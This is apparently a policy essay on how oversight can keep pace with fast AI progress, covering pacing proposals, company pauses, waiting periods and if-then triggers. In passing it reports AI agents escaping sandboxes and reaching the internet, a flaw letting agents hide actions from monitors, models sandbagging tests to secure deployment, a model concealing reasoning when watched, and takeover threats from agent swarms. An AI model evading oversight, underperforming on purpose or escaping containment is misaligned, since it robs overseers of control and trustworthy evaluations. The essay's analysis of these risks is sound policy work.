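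*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing the people as well, to check whether they still understand what automated research is producing. This seems particularly useful for regulators, because an agency with excellent monitoring software can still fail if none of its staff can explain why the software raised an alarm or notice when it missed one.

Using AI systems for oversight does not remove the time that people spend deciding. An AI system could summarise ten thousand public comments overnight, but the people affected by a rule need time to learn about it and object if the decision is to be theirs.

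### Letting AI make the decision

An institution could save that time too by letting AI decide. The whole correction cycle might then take minutes. Whether this still counted as correction in the process theorists' sense would depend on what role people kept.

In some versions of scalable oversight, people align the first AI, which helps to align a stronger one, and so on, and people no longer take part once the systems pass human ability. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) object to leaving people out in this way in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*. Citing Shen and colleagues' view that human values change, they propose a method that keeps people, or a human-level AI standing in for them, at the core.

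A superhuman planner divides a task into parts simple enough for a human-level AI to solve and judge. The human-level AI does each part and grades the result. The planner then combines the parts, and a separate program checks whether the whole solution is correct. In training, the planner is rewarded for a correct solution and for high grades on the parts. People keep retraining the human-level AI as their values change, and the planner learns the new values through the grades.

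One example is an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. The task consists of asking each guest what they like, finding a place that suits everyone and booking a table. Each part is harmless by itself, but if the planner combines them badly, the agent books a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned and only then looks for one that everybody likes.

Mai and colleagues assume that good parts will usually add up to a good whole, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption for their method. They suggest limiting how a planner can combine the parts, keeping the parts large enough that most of the difficulty lies inside them, and having the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole plan. These measures would help with the restaurant example. But a plan to reorganise a national health service would have far more ways to fail through interactions between its parts, and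 a summary might leave out the interaction that caused the failure.

The proposal keeps human values in the system, which is better than training the first model and then leaving it alone. But people mainly serve to teach the AI that stands in for them. They don't see the superhuman tasks or decide between plans. Many process theorists would want more, because they think people find out what they want partly by dealing with particular cases. A city council might discover what it thinks about predictive policing only when residents complain about the patrols. If an AI settles such complaints by predicting what the council would have said last year, the council has less reason to change its mind and nothing new to teach the AI.

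People can still correct AI systems by delegating some decisions to other AI systems. A city lets a food inspector close a dirty kitchen without asking the council first. The decision is still the city's in an important sense, because the owner can appeal and the council can change the rules or dismiss the inspector. AI could have a similar role, especially for quick and reversible actions such as pausing a suspicious training run. OpenAI's default of pausing unless someone shows that an alarm is false already works a little like this.

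Carlsmith describes a comparable arrangement for research, in which people follow the work as it appears and intervene only when they see a problem. They would need to see enough of the work to notice problems. Checking each of the 1,601 methods in the August study for an hour would take one person 40 working weeks. With cheating in 2.4% of methods, a random sample of 100 would include at least one case about 91% of the time. If only one method in the whole set were dangerous, the sample would include it 6% of the time.

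Sampling therefore suits common faults that people can repair later. People would have to examine each potentially irreversible decision before it took effect, even though this is slow. Giving an AI system control of a power grid is one example. An institution could sort decisions this way and delegate most of them.

If people could no longer overrule an AI overseer, because they didn't understand its decisions or because it resisted them, they couldn't correct its faults. Developers would then have to make sure that the overseer was aligned before they handed over the decisions, so the process view would have turned into the property view.

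## Slowing AI development so that oversight can catch up

AI overseers could shorten the correction time, T. Governments and companies could instead lengthen D, the time AI capability takes to double, so that institutions can keep pace without working faster. An auditor who visits once a year, using tests that stay useful until capability has quadrupled, keeps pace only if D is at least six months. With D near four months, AI companies would have to slow to about two-thirds of their present speed. If AI's help with research has already cut D to two months, they would have to slow to a third. By the same standard, a law that takes 40 months to apply needs a D of 20 months, so yearly audits would need a much smaller slowdown than legislation would.

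### Limiting growth, delaying release and stopping

People use "slowing" for three measures that affect D differently. One is limiting capability growth, which lengthens D. Companies could do this by, for example, training with less computing power or keeping AI out of part of their research.

Delaying a release gives testers more time before the public gets a model, but the company can keep improving its models internally. If it holds each model for six months and D, the doubling time, is four months, its best internal model will be about 2.8 times as capable as the one it sells. Users, journalists and regulators would then know less about the newest systems than they do now. Delays also do little to prevent harm that begins inside a company, as the Hugging Face attack did. The newsletter ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing, because capability keeps growing at the same rate,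 though it thinks American regulation is heading towards them.

Stopping development makes D infinite. Even the slowest institution could then catch up, provided that the stop lasted and people used the time.

Supporters of a limit on growth do not all want progress to be slower than it is today. The AI policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", wrote in a post quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Suppose D is four months now and would fall to one month without pacing, but only to three months with it. With pacing, capability would grow 16-fold between yearly audits, compared with eightfold now and about 4,000-fold without pacing. Institutions would still fall further behind, but more slowly than they would without pacing.

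### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was his worry about the Hugging Face attack. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

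Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Some bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies.

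Eleven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law for the companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, both describe:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, and not only when they release it.
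- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside every company the law covers.
- Companies would observe a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

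The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. Amodei notes that AI companies have used AI in their research for years, often for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, each model could build its successor without anyone intervening or understanding what is happening. Amodei thinks any company would be wrong to allow that. A waiting period lets companies keep the ordinary uses while putting a gap between generations of models. He would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially.

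### What companies have done so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed some of their own work. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. The table leaves out this pause because it is a release delay.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Use of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capability | Two weeks | Strengthening and attacking its own research systems, and extending monitoring |
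| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September 2026 | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days | Having agents try to break out, then repairing the flaws they found |
| Anthropic delays pre-training its next model, November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Improving alignment and protecting the model's weights from theft |
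| Anthropic adopts a waiting period for new frontier models | Concern about self-improvement | 14 days per model | Only safety and security research may use the new model |

OpenAI's August pause was part of a wider slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed this work again case by case. OpenAI gave safety research priority in the move to secure systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two-week pause, while the company used smaller runs and evaluations to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

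In September, agents that OpenAI was using to test its defences escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool used across much of the web. OpenAI reported no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, and resumed training on 1 October after the 11-day pause.

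Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own models found many of them. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days, 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks. The pauses held back at most this much, because each covered only part of a company's research. They mainly gave engineers time to repair specific faults. They are good evidence that a company can stop quickly once it recognises a danger, but weak evidence that it would accept slower progress for a year.

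### How much time a waiting period buys

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that once self-improvement takes off, Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude, a number he calls an optimistic guess. If nothing progresses during each wait, 14 days per generation adds 84 days. By the same calculation, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days.

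The delay might be even shorter than 84 days, because research would continue during the wait with the help of older models. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the previous one did, the work a company does while waiting w days would have taken w ÷ s days with the new model. The wait therefore delays the company by only w × (1 − 1/s) days. The table gives the delay over six generations.

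| Waiting period | If research stops during the wait | If the new model makes research 3 times as fast | If it makes research 1.25 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 84 days | 56 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 240 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 360 days | 108 days |

A waiting period therefore does a company little harm when each model is a modest improvement, and a lot when each is a large one. That suits its purpose, since large improvements are the dangerous ones. But at today's pace it would not lengthen D much, and auditors who inspect once a year would gain little.

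Requiring each model to wait before it helps build its successor limits how fast a chain of models can improve itself. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. If every generation doubled capability, those limits would allow yearly growth of 16-fold, 64-fold and about 67 million-fold. Training takes time too, so 26 generations a year is unrealistic, but a 14-day wait still seems unlikely to restrain a fast takeoff. Amodei calls Anthropic's version of the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

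Even the largest of these figures would give institutions only modest time. The 540 days are about as long as Illinois will take to get from signing its AI law to the first audits. The 84 days would have covered the 46 days between the Hugging Face attack and the outside reports on it, but not much more.

### Would companies use the time well?

Extra time helps only if people use it well. Amodei says this is why he thought the slowdown that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers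 spent it on alignment.

Automated alignment researchers make each extra week more productive. In the newsletter Noahpinion, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cite an experiment in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two people given similar time. Anthropic's waiting period lets a new model, the company's best researcher at that point, do safety work for two weeks before it does any capability research. Automated researchers help only with problems that have a test, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give.

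So far, companies have reported using the time mostly for computer security. That was sensible after agents had broken out of a sandbox, but improving sandboxes does not test whether a model would accept being shut down. Amodei also wants pacing to give the public time to deliberate, but a six-week delay that a company announces after it has begun does not help a legislature, which would need to know in advance how long it had.

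Outsiders also find it hard to tell why a company has slowed down. In its report on OpenAI's August pause, the Chinese business outlet Yicai said some commenters suspected that companies might use safety as marketing or to explain a training run that had gone badly. Investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company halted new sign-ups to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing power, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff. None of this shows that the August pause was insincere, but embedded evaluators would be able to say whether it was.

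### Rivals who do not slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it is hard to choose caution without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes this worry.

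Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, disputes the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the tenth essay of his series on the alignment problem, he imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes.

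To see what follows, give extinction a value of 0, survival in a world your country leads 100, survival in a world the other leads 50, and survival in a shared world 75. If both rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. These are the expected values for your country:

| | The other goes slowly | The other rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You go slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

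A country does better by rushing if its rival rushes, and by going slowly if its rival goes slowly, even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will chase hares if they expect the others to desert. Each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, so a country that announces that its rival is bound to race may help to make it true.

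Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real situation is this favourable. The arrangement fails if one side thinks the danger is small. A country that believed rushing carried only a 5% risk would expect 95 from rushing alone and at most 75 from a shared world, so it would rush whatever the other did. Some important players may think this way. Parekh recounts that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's first essay within hours, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, disagreed and the US government called the idea a hoax.

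A company that is ahead can slow down for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". According to Amodei, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company three months ahead would have time for two delays like Anthropic's before a rival caught up.

### China

The same question arises between countries, and President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to work out how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that gap, because American companies often wait longer before releasing their best models.

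Much of China's position in AI depends on following American companies closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and buy training data for less a few months after American companies do. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", as in cycling, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind. That figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, which estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. This should put them about 13 months ahead, according to the institute, but distillation cuts that lead by about half.

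If capability depends on computing power in the same way throughout, these figures suggest that each doubling is worth about three months, since sixteen times is four doublings. American companies that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of a 13-month lead. After drafting, they would still be three to five months ahead, depending on whether drafting closes the gap by a fixed number of months or by half. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on inputs would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Release delays would probably preserve the real gap or even widen it, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy.

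The estimates rest on scarce evidence, mostly experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are weakest for software engineering, where they matter most because AI needs that skill to improve itself and to attack computer systems. ChinaTalk thinks this is also where Chinese companies benefit most from American companies' work and are closest to catching up. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning, which Anthropic says has cut the data that copiers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around this. Customers can still see a model's code and actions, so rivals can still learn from them.

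Amodei proposes slowing down at home while denying China the means to catch up. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, end remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. These measures might lengthen the US lead, but they could make Chinese leaders less willing to join the global coordination he also wants.

Even with a secure lead, the United States can gain only limited time by slowing down alone. Suppose an American company would reach a dangerous level of capability in six months, and Chinese companies, with no one to follow, would reach it 13 months after that. If American companies slow down, the world gains at most 13 months before somebody reaches that level. That is near the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and a longer delay requires an agreement with China.

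Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers the China objection by arguing that safety rules are cheap. It lists proposals such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether a model can attack infrastructure. The argument is a good defence of those rules, but it doesn't cover pacing, which slows a company's progress by design.

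### Antitrust law and enforcement

American antitrust law is very strict about agreements between competitors to restrict output, because they usually raise prices. A pact between AI companies to hold back better models could look much like one. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Lawyers have taken an interest in his plan, and Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) say a new phase in the discussion of AI began with his September essay.

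The antitrust objection is strongest against the voluntary pause that Altman discussed coordinating with rivals. It doesn't apply to a company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic has, because there is no agreement. A law that imposes the same waiting period on every company would also remove the problem, because companies would be obeying a rule, not making an agreement. The suspicion behind antitrust law is still useful, because leading companies could gain from rules that newcomers find expensive. Amodei's proposal reduces that risk by covering only companies at or near the frontier.

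To enforce a waiting period, an agency would need to know how a company uses its own model. Many tasks serve both safety and capability. If a safety team uses the model to speed up a training script during the 14 days, others can later use the faster script to train a stronger model. Companies might also build a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last, so that none counts as having "significantly greater capabilities". To prevent this, an agency would need to measure the total gain over several models.

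Embedded evaluators are well placed to settle such questions because they can read internal records and talk to staff, but the records can be incomplete. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review at OpenAI had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

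Limits on training would be easier to enforce. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments can put pressure on. Altman and Brockman also propose a common measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They call it the closest thing to a model's IQ, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive. If every company did so, regulators could estimate D directly instead of relying on a few outside evaluators.

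### The case for stopping altogether

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading the second essay.

How much AI development needs to slow depends on how early people can detect danger. If tests reveal dangerous faults well before they become irreversible, as Barak expects, a moderate slowdown gives people time to react. If the worst faults stay hidden until the system can act on them, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, slowing down only delays the same catastrophe a little. Slowing development is therefore a better answer to premise 2, that institutions are too slow, than to premises 3 and 4.

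Häggström also argues on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. He objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. He supports a policy of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which its advocates call SURA. Carlsmith's analysis supports part of this, since a company that leaves the race can put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use. But the remaining companies keep creating the risk it wanted to avoid, and it can no longer influence them by being at the frontier.

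Amodei rejects stopping AI development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason is about competition, so the other two would still apply if every country agreed to stop.

A complete stop could halt the alignment research it was meant to allow time for, because much of that research needs capable models. Chips and ideas could also accumulate during the stop, so that capability jumped when it ended. Carlsmith calls this an overhang. He also worries that enforcing restraint internationally would concentrate power over AI in few hands. He still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be restraining AI a good deal.

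Some legislators want to ban only AI above a certain level of capability. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Altman and Brockman come close to this position. They write that they would rather never create a superintelligence than have humanity lose control of its future, and that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control if it were far beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, and say AI companies should not set those limits alone. Such a cap answers premise 3 in a way that slower growth can't, because it keeps AI within the range that people can still judge. Deciding where that range ends would be difficult.

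### Is the remedy circular?

Slowing AI down requires governments and companies to act quickly and together, but the argument for doing so starts from the claim that they can't. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. If institutions are that slow, they may be no better at slowing AI than at correcting it.

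The record since September gives the charge some support. If D were four months, capability would have grown by more than half in the 79 days between Amodei's two essays. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled but may move when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The president could still veto a bill. International agreement would probably take longer. Scientific American reported that, before Amodei's essays, Anthropic had floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms control for intermediate-range missiles. American and Soviet negotiators took six years to reach the 1987 treaty on those missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, a critic quoted in the magazine, doubted that Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down.

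But a slow institution can make one decision that spares it many later ones. Suppose a pacing law takes 18 months to pass and apply, and then doubles D from four months to eight. Capability grows about 23-fold before the law takes effect, which is a serious loss. Over the next three years, though, it grows about 23-fold again instead of about 500-fold, and every audit, court case and new rule in those years benefits. The legislature doesn't have to be fast after that, because an agency could adjust the length of the waiting period, as Amodei suggests, and agencies can decide such things in weeks.

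So the argument isn't strictly circular, but it depends on the first decision coming in time. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a law that takes 18 months would come too late to prevent this. Until then, companies would have to restrain themselves voluntarily, and Amodei accepts that a single company breaking its commitments could endanger the public.

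Acting early also means acting on less information, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. A legislature that fixed the waiting period today would be choosing between 14 and 90 days with little evidence about either. Carlsmith's idea of "building the brakes" would require less commitment from legislators, because people would set up the means to restrain AI now and use them only if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Legislators who think the risk is small would give up little by voting for this, since they would expect the restraints never to be needed.

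## Rules and triggers decided in advance

If legislators set up the means to restrain AI now, and use them only if danger appears, they do most of their arguing before the emergency. A town can prepare for floods in the same way. In January, the council agrees that the police will close the riverside road when the river reaches four metres at the bridge. Councillors can argue about the figure for weeks because nobody is in danger yet. On the night of the flood, an officer reads the gauge and closes the road.

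For AI, deciding in advance would remove the deciding step from the correction cycle. The regulator in the earlier example needed 12 months, including four to decide. If it had already decided, it would need only eight, and capability that doubles every four months would grow fourfold instead of eightfold. If AI also made the other steps ten times as fast, the cycle would take about 24 days and capability would grow by about 15%. Deciding in advance and speeding up the other steps with AI work well together because deciding is the step AI helps with least.

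Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises that require a developer to have safeguards Y in place if its model has capability X, and to delay deployment if it needs more time. Leading AI companies now publish policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they tend to share, including conditions for halting deployment or further development, a timetable for testing, and arrangements for updating the policy.

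### Where a trigger can fail

A trigger needs an indicator that someone measures, a threshold, an agreed response, and a person or body required to carry it out. In the flood example, these are the gauge, the four-metre mark, closing the road, and the police.

The indicator may measure the wrong thing, or the right thing badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that assessments under these policies check whether a model has any of the capabilities the developer specified beforehand, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The result is useful only if the test measures the specified capability, and testers will underestimate a model if they don't draw out everything it can do. A podcast episode by 80,000 Hours (2026) adds that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when the models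 worked out that a high score would prevent their deployment.

A threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. Suppose safeguards take eight months to build and capability doubles every four. The threshold must then be two doublings below the dangerous level, at a quarter of it. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same threshold gives only four months' warning, and it should have been set at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. Setting a threshold in advance therefore requires guessing how fast capability will grow.

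A low threshold has a drawback too, because it can produce many false alarms. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. About two in three alarms would then be false. After several false alarms, a company might understandably raise the threshold, possibly just before a dangerous model arrives.

A response decided in advance may be something nobody knows how to do yet, because it is hard to specify safeguards for an ability that no model has had. It may also waste effort. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements for future models, requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance work. The company also found that its lists had missed some of the biggest risks.

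Finally, someone needs the authority to act on a trigger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which plans for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to start an emergency pause, and that a board of technical experts have binding authority. A rule like this could have helped OpenAI's staff before the Hugging Face attack. If the company had agreed in advance to stop any run in which an agent reached the internet without permission, the people who saw this happen in May would not have had to decide whether to stop the run.

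### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had a rule for models that are very good at hacking. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, it also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

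In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra for several days and consulted experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, without waiting for proof, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had done the same in 2025 when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. This was sensible, because OpenAI did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September. A rule that required confirmation would have taken effect 26 days later than OpenAI acted, and only two days before release.

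OpenAI first responded with the pauses in Astra work described in the previous section. It also isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can call in a security team to interrupt it. The company said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model before release.

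When OpenAI confirmed the rating, it also restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop long tasks, even ones unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, while for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. False alarms therefore disrupt paying customers' work, which gives the company a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards later.

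On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company has ever "broadly deployed". The release came 28 days after the first warning. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 17% in that time.

OpenAI moved quickly because it had defined Critical before it had a Critical model, so it could spend August on safeguards instead of definitions. The result is harder to judge, because the rule turned out to allow a broad release within four weeks.

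According to an 80,000 Hours podcast, safety testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The podcast is a case for slowing AI down and gives the testers' verdict in one sentence, so their full view may have been more qualified.

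Even so, the episode exposes a gap in the trigger. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, but the testers' doubts were about what it would choose to do. A low hacking score would have changed how OpenAI handled Astra, while the testers' doubts, if 80,000 Hours is right, did not stop the release.

### How company commitments have held

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The policy still adds safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* noted in September.

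80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 OpenAI updated its framework to say it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

The companies have a reasonable argument for these exceptions, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to careless ones. But the exceptions also let one careless company release the others from their commitments. Suppose five companies have such a clause, and each has an independent 10% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is about 41%, and the clause then frees the others.

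OpenAI's clause can release every company from its restraints when one is reckless. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) instead proposed that when one developer's tests find a dangerous capability, that developer pauses and the others pause related research too. They study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. This scheme needs an agreement between competitors, so it faces the same antitrust problem as Amodei's coordination plans.

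Some promises have no indicator, including Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. The promise would be easier to rely on if Anthropic named some results that would change its mind, such as a model resisting shutdown in several independent tests.

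### Putting the triggers into law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that legislation is too slow for technology that improves exponentially. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He welcomes early government actions but worries that even these are at least a year behind.

The essay also explains why he did not ask for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Rules written then might have required pointless work and missed the real dangers. So Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that legislators could write better-targeted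 rules later.

Amodei now thinks the risks are definite enough for binding rules modeled on aircraft regulation. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. This law would contain all four parts of a trigger, although the word "unacceptable" leaves much of the threshold undefined.

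Amodei would also use advance rules to speed some things up. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI's prediction of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so that they could start using the predictions as soon as they were good enough.

His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further by proposing capability checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing it further or deploying it. The developer would have to show that the model was safe, which testers reportedly could not do for Astra. Checkpoints would also apply during development, whereas the June proposal focused on release.

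80,000 Hours compares a checkpoint to making a builder prove that a skyscraper is sound before adding more floors. A checkpoint delays a company only for as long as the problem takes to fix, so a company that can immediately prove its model safe loses almost no time. But checkpoints usually apply once a model is already close to dangerous, when hackers could steal it or it might try to escape.

Amodei also considers limits on computing power, but thinks companies could evade them more easily than behavioural assessments. He is probably right about companies, because they can find more efficient ways to train. But the model itself may recognise a behavioural assessment, so a law that used both compute limits and assessments would be harder to evade than one that used either alone. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) similarly recommends combining limits on resources, safety standards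 that a company must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

Leicht also gives a political reason to prepare early. He expects American politicians to want to slow AI soon, whether or not China agrees. If nobody has designed a good mechanism by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as banning new models or shutting down a laboratory or two.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a threshold based on risk itself. For example, companies could be required to create less than a 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors judging whether they comply. This would cover dangers that a list of capabilities leaves out. But a constant 1% a month adds up to about 30% over three years, and assessors would need a way to estimate such a small probability for an event that has never happened. The project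 acknowledges that its proposal needs more preparation than the alternatives and may be hard to carry out competently.

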